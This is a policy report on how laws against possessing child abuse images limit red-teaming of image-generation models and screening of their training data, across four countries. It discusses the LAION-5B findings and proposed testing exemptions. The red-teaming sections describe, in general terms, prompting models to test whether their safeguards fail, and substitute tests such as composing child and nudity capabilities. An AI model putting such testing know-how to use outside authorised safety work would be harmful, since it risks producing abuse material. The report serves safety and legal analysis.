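Payment companies raise a different problem because they can force a site to change its rules without a legislative vote or court review. Victims may reasonably point out that these companies acted when governments had not. But payment companies are protecting their own reputations, so they may also cut off lawful adult material. They also have less influence over Hugging Face, which sells computing services to businesses, than over a site that depends on small card payments from individual users.

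## How do possession laws limit safety testing and training data?

The most direct way to test whether an image model will produce AI child sexual abuse material is to prompt it to do so. If the safeguards fail, the company has made an illegal image and possesses it until someone deletes the file. Publishers of open-weight models need such tests most, because they can change little after release. Possession laws also affect training data, since a developer who copies billions of pictures from the web may copy pictures of real abuse.

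### Testing in Britain and the United States

English courts treat deliberately calling up an indecent image of a child on a screen as making it, so a tester who deletes the result at once has still committed an offence. The Protection of Children Act 1978 excuses people who need to make such an image to prevent or investigate crime, but they must prove it was necessary, and no court appears to have decided whether a company's routine tests qualify. The Home Office seems to have thought this exception inadequate. Its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) described companies as "legally blocked" from testing their models or facing "significant legal risk" if they did.

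*How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) explains that American federal law has no exemption for testers either. Prosecutors could use child pornography laws against a tester if the picture shows an identifiable child, and obscenity law if the child is invented. The ruling in Anderegg's case would hardly help a company, because it protects only private possession at home. The defence for people with fewer than three images covers only possession, and a serious test could produce hundreds.

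An American online service that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), though it has no duty to search for it. The largest services risk a fine of up to $850,000 the first time they knowingly and wilfully fail to report. Since 2024, services have also had to preserve what they report for a year, because police had struggled to pursue cases when companies deleted the evidence sooner. Keeping such an image to improve a model may still be a crime.

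Congress wrote the reporting duty with customers' crimes in mind. If a company's tester generates a reportable image, an accurate report would name an employee as the person who made the image. A company that only publishes model weights and runs no online service may have no reporting duty.

### What developers test instead

Thorn, an American nonprofit that builds child protection software, suggests testing separately whether a model can draw a child and whether it can draw a naked adult. If it can do both, Thorn assumes that it can combine them. Neither test needs an illegal picture. A developer can then remove one of these abilities, usually the ability to draw nudity, or keep pictures of children out of any model trained on adult sexual content.

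This method overstates the danger of some models because it doesn't test whether their safeguards would block the combination. It can also make a filtered model look safer than it is. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani about preliminary results from a model whose developers had filtered out about 94 percent of the training data for a concept such as children. The model could still produce an image of a child wearing glasses.

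Some developers work with people who can legally handle the images. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* commits the company to assessing models before hosting them, and its list of commitments mentions working with law enforcement "where possible" to do this legally. Working through partners is slow, however. Thorn's engineers, who don't store abuse images themselves, have to wait for partners to tell them how a detection tool performed before they can fix it.

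Tech Coalition's industry guide, *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, advises companies to imitate offenders' behavior while staying "within applicable legal boundaries". These aims conflict because offenders ignore those boundaries. *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, by Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, argues that existing AI safety research rests on assumptions that don't fit the legal limits on this work. For example, researchers usually evaluate a safeguard by counting how often it fails, but here each failure would create an illegal image.

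Few companies describe their tests publicly, possibly because they fear the legal consequences, so it is hard to tell how thorough the substitutes are.

### The British technology testing defence

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers make regulations that protect authorised testers from prosecution. A tester may investigate whether somebody built a tool to create prohibited material, or check whether an ordinary tool can create it. The power also covers tools the tester did not make, so ministers could authorise a charity to examine a suspicious fine-tuned model from a repository.

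According to the government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), the authorised testers could include AI developers and child protection organisations such as the Internet Watch Foundation. In *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) expects ministers to authorise only "a small number of organisations". An independent researcher or a volunteer group that publishes a model would probably have to keep using substitutes.

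The defence can cover child sexual abuse material, extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. The Act lists the offences, including making and possessing indecent images of children, possessing a tool for generating them, and creating, requesting or sharing synthetic intimate images of adults.

The list omits section 66I, which makes it an offence to make or supply a generator of fake nudes of adults. A tester who adapts a model to see whether it would produce such fakes would have to rely on that section's own defences, or argue that no reasonable person would think a sealed test copy was made to generate them. The list also omits two of the November 2026 pornography offences, which cover depictions of sex between relatives and of people pretending to be under 16. Ministers can add offences to the list by regulation.

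The Act lets ministers attach conditions to an authorisation, suspend or withdraw it, charge fees, and make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. The Act left the detailed safeguards for later. AISI said it would work with the Home Office and outside experts to help design safeguards that stop images from leaking, limit the tests and protect the wellbeing of researchers who have to look at the results.

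Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, promised "rigorous oversight" in November 2025, according to Parallel Parliament. Both Houses must approve the regulations, but they won't vote on individual testers because the Home Office considers choosing them an administrative matter.

The power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but ministers do not appear to have made any regulations by early December. Until they do, nobody can be authorised, and British companies face the same legal risk as before the Act.

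Developers and sites that host models do have written guidance in a safety protocol that Thorn wrote jointly with AISI and announced in December 2025 (Thorn, 2025). AISI concedes that checking base models before release cannot fully prevent misuse, particularly of open-weight models that people run on their own computers.

### American proposals

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, has made the best-known American proposal. She wants Congress to pass a narrow "safe harbor" law protecting companies that try to make their models produce abuse images so they can fix the models. She called for immediate hearings after the Grok affair, according to Stanford HAI's *Riana Pfefferkorn*. Congress does not appear to have passed such a law.

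The Justice Department could act without Congress by promising not to prosecute testers. It took a similar step in 2022, when it told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith computer security research under the main federal hacking law. But a later administration could withdraw such a promise, just as it could an executive order. Private agreements between the department and individual companies would protect only those companies. Arkansas has written an exception for testing into its own possession law, but that exception doesn't protect anyone from federal charges.

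Opponents fear that offenders would pose as safety workers. Pfefferkorn would limit the protection to a named company's employees and contractors. This is a reasonable answer, but it would exclude many independent researchers. She has also met politicians who see the idea as a favour to large technology companies.

A safe harbour would help only companies that want to test. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, a blog post on her proposal, supports the change but doubts that xAI is very interested in making its model safer. Congress could deal with this by requiring tests as well as permitting them.

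Lawmakers have been more willing to protect companies that help the police. BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025) summarises a bill to shield approved cloud companies from liability when they store child abuse images for law enforcement. The bill passed one chamber in May 2026. A bill to protect safety testers could copy its structure, with approved organisations, security requirements and a defined purpose.

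### Australia and South Korea

Australia's Criminal Code excuses some conduct that benefits the public and involves child abuse material, including scientific research, but the research needs a minister's written approval. There appears to be no general exemption for AI developers. Yet the eSafety Commissioner's industry standard requires providers of high-impact image generators to test their models. The standard can't authorise what the Code forbids, so providers presumably have to meet this duty with substitute tests that the Code allows.

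South Korea appears to have no testing exemption either. A tester would face at least five years in prison if a court classed an image they generated as child and youth sexual exploitation material.

Article 14-2, which covers fakes of adults, restricts testers less than its breadth suggests. A company can test an undressing feature on adult volunteers who have agreed in writing, or on invented people, without committing an offence. But neither method shows whether the model will produce nudes of a famous singer on request. Creating such a fake is also a crime in England, but a company there could try to prove a reasonable excuse, a defence that Article 14-2 lacks.

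The Korean offence matters more to people who handle fakes that others have made. A moderator who opens a reported picture to decide whether to delete it is viewing it, and usually knows what it is, so the intent requirement gives no protection. The best defence is Article 20 of the Criminal Act, which excuses acts done under other laws or in the course of legitimate business, and other acts that don't offend social norms. Since Korean law obliges online services to delete illegal sexual images, a moderator doing that job should be safe, but one who keeps a private collection of examples would not be.

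Researchers have a weaker claim because no law requires them to view the images. A Korean academic who saves fakes from a Telegram group to study them would have to persuade a court that the research justified saving them, and no published ruling appears to settle the point. In England, the academic could lawfully keep most fakes of adults. Korean researchers can avoid the risk by studying the messages and discarding the pictures, but then they cannot measure, for example, how realistic the fakes have become.

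### What Stanford found in LAION-5B

The best-known case of abuse images in training data involved LAION-5B, a public list of nearly six billion image links with captions. Developers trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on parts of it. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included 3,226 links to suspected child sexual abuse material, and that outside organisations had confirmed 1,008 of them.

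Thiel had to look for abuse images without illegally possessing them, so he relied mainly on software that compared the hashes of images with those of known abuse images. Canada's child protection centre helped to verify the matches.

LAION, the German nonprofit behind the list, took it offline. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, having removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 confirmed ones, that matched lists from the Internet Watch Foundation, the Canadian centre and Stanford. The cleaning did not affect copies people had already downloaded or models already trained on the images. The company that had published Stable Diffusion 1.5 removed it from Hugging Face the same month without giving a reason, but the model remained available through other users' copies.

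### How developers check data now

Developers now combine hash matching, which finds images that investigators have already catalogued, with classifiers, which are models trained to recognise abuse. Classifiers estimate whether a new image is illegal, with some errors. Thorn's *Solutions for AI* (2025), a sales document, advertises both, along with a tool that screens text in training data. Stability AI has promised to remove and report any abuse images it finds in its data, and to separate depictions of children from adult sexual content.

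These checks can find a large amount of suspected abuse material. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that NCMEC had received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, most of them from Amazon, which had found such material in data it had gathered for training. NCMEC complained that Amazon's reports lacked the details police would need to trace the images. Amazon had set its software to flag broadly, so some matches were probably false.

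A Senate bill would encourage this work. The Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse* reports that Republican John Cornyn and Democrat Andy Kim want to reduce the risk of companies unintentionally helping people make new abuse images. AISI still lists reliable detection in training data among the unsolved technical problems.

### When does a copied dataset become a crime?

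LAION-5B contained the web addresses of images, so a developer who wants to train on it has to download them, and may then be storing abuse images. In all four countries, guilt depends on what the developer knew or had reason to suspect, so someone who unknowingly copies a thousand illegal files among billions should not be convicted.

A developer's legal position changes once it learns that its data contains illegal images. British law gives a defence to a person who had not seen an image and had no cause to suspect what it was, but anyone with an old copy of LAION-5B has had cause to suspect since December 2023. In South Korea, where possession is a continuing crime, the offence would start when the developer realised what the files contained and kept them.

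NudeNet, a smaller dataset that researchers used to train nudity detectors, shows how this can happen to somebody with good intentions. In 2025 the Canadian centre found more than 120 images of known abuse victims among the dataset's 700,000 pictures, which had been circulating on an academic file-sharing site since 2019. It investigated after a tip from an independent developer. According to 404 Media, Google had closed his accounts when he uploaded the dataset to its cloud storage. He faced no charges but was locked out of his email for months.

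### Can a model itself be an illegal image?

British, American and Australian law all treat stored data as an image if a computer can convert it into one. Prosecutors could try to apply that rule to a model's weights, but then nearly every capable image model would be illegal to possess. The British government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* contradicts that reading, because it treats even models optimised for abuse imagery as legal until section 46A takes effect.

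The argument that a model is itself illegal to possess is stronger if the model has memorised an abuse image. In 2023 researchers extracted about a hundred near-copies of training images from Stable Diffusion, after generating 175 million pictures and concentrating on images that appeared many times in the training data. A model could in principle memorise an abuse image in the same way if its training data repeated the image often enough. No court in the four countries appears to have decided whether that would make the model illegal to possess. The nearest English ruling is in a copyright case, Getty Images v Stability AI, in which the High Court held in November 2025 that Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs because the model did not store them.

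A regulator might order a company to delete such a model anyway. In 2021 the FTC made a photo app called Everalbum delete the facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. An order like that would not remove copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.
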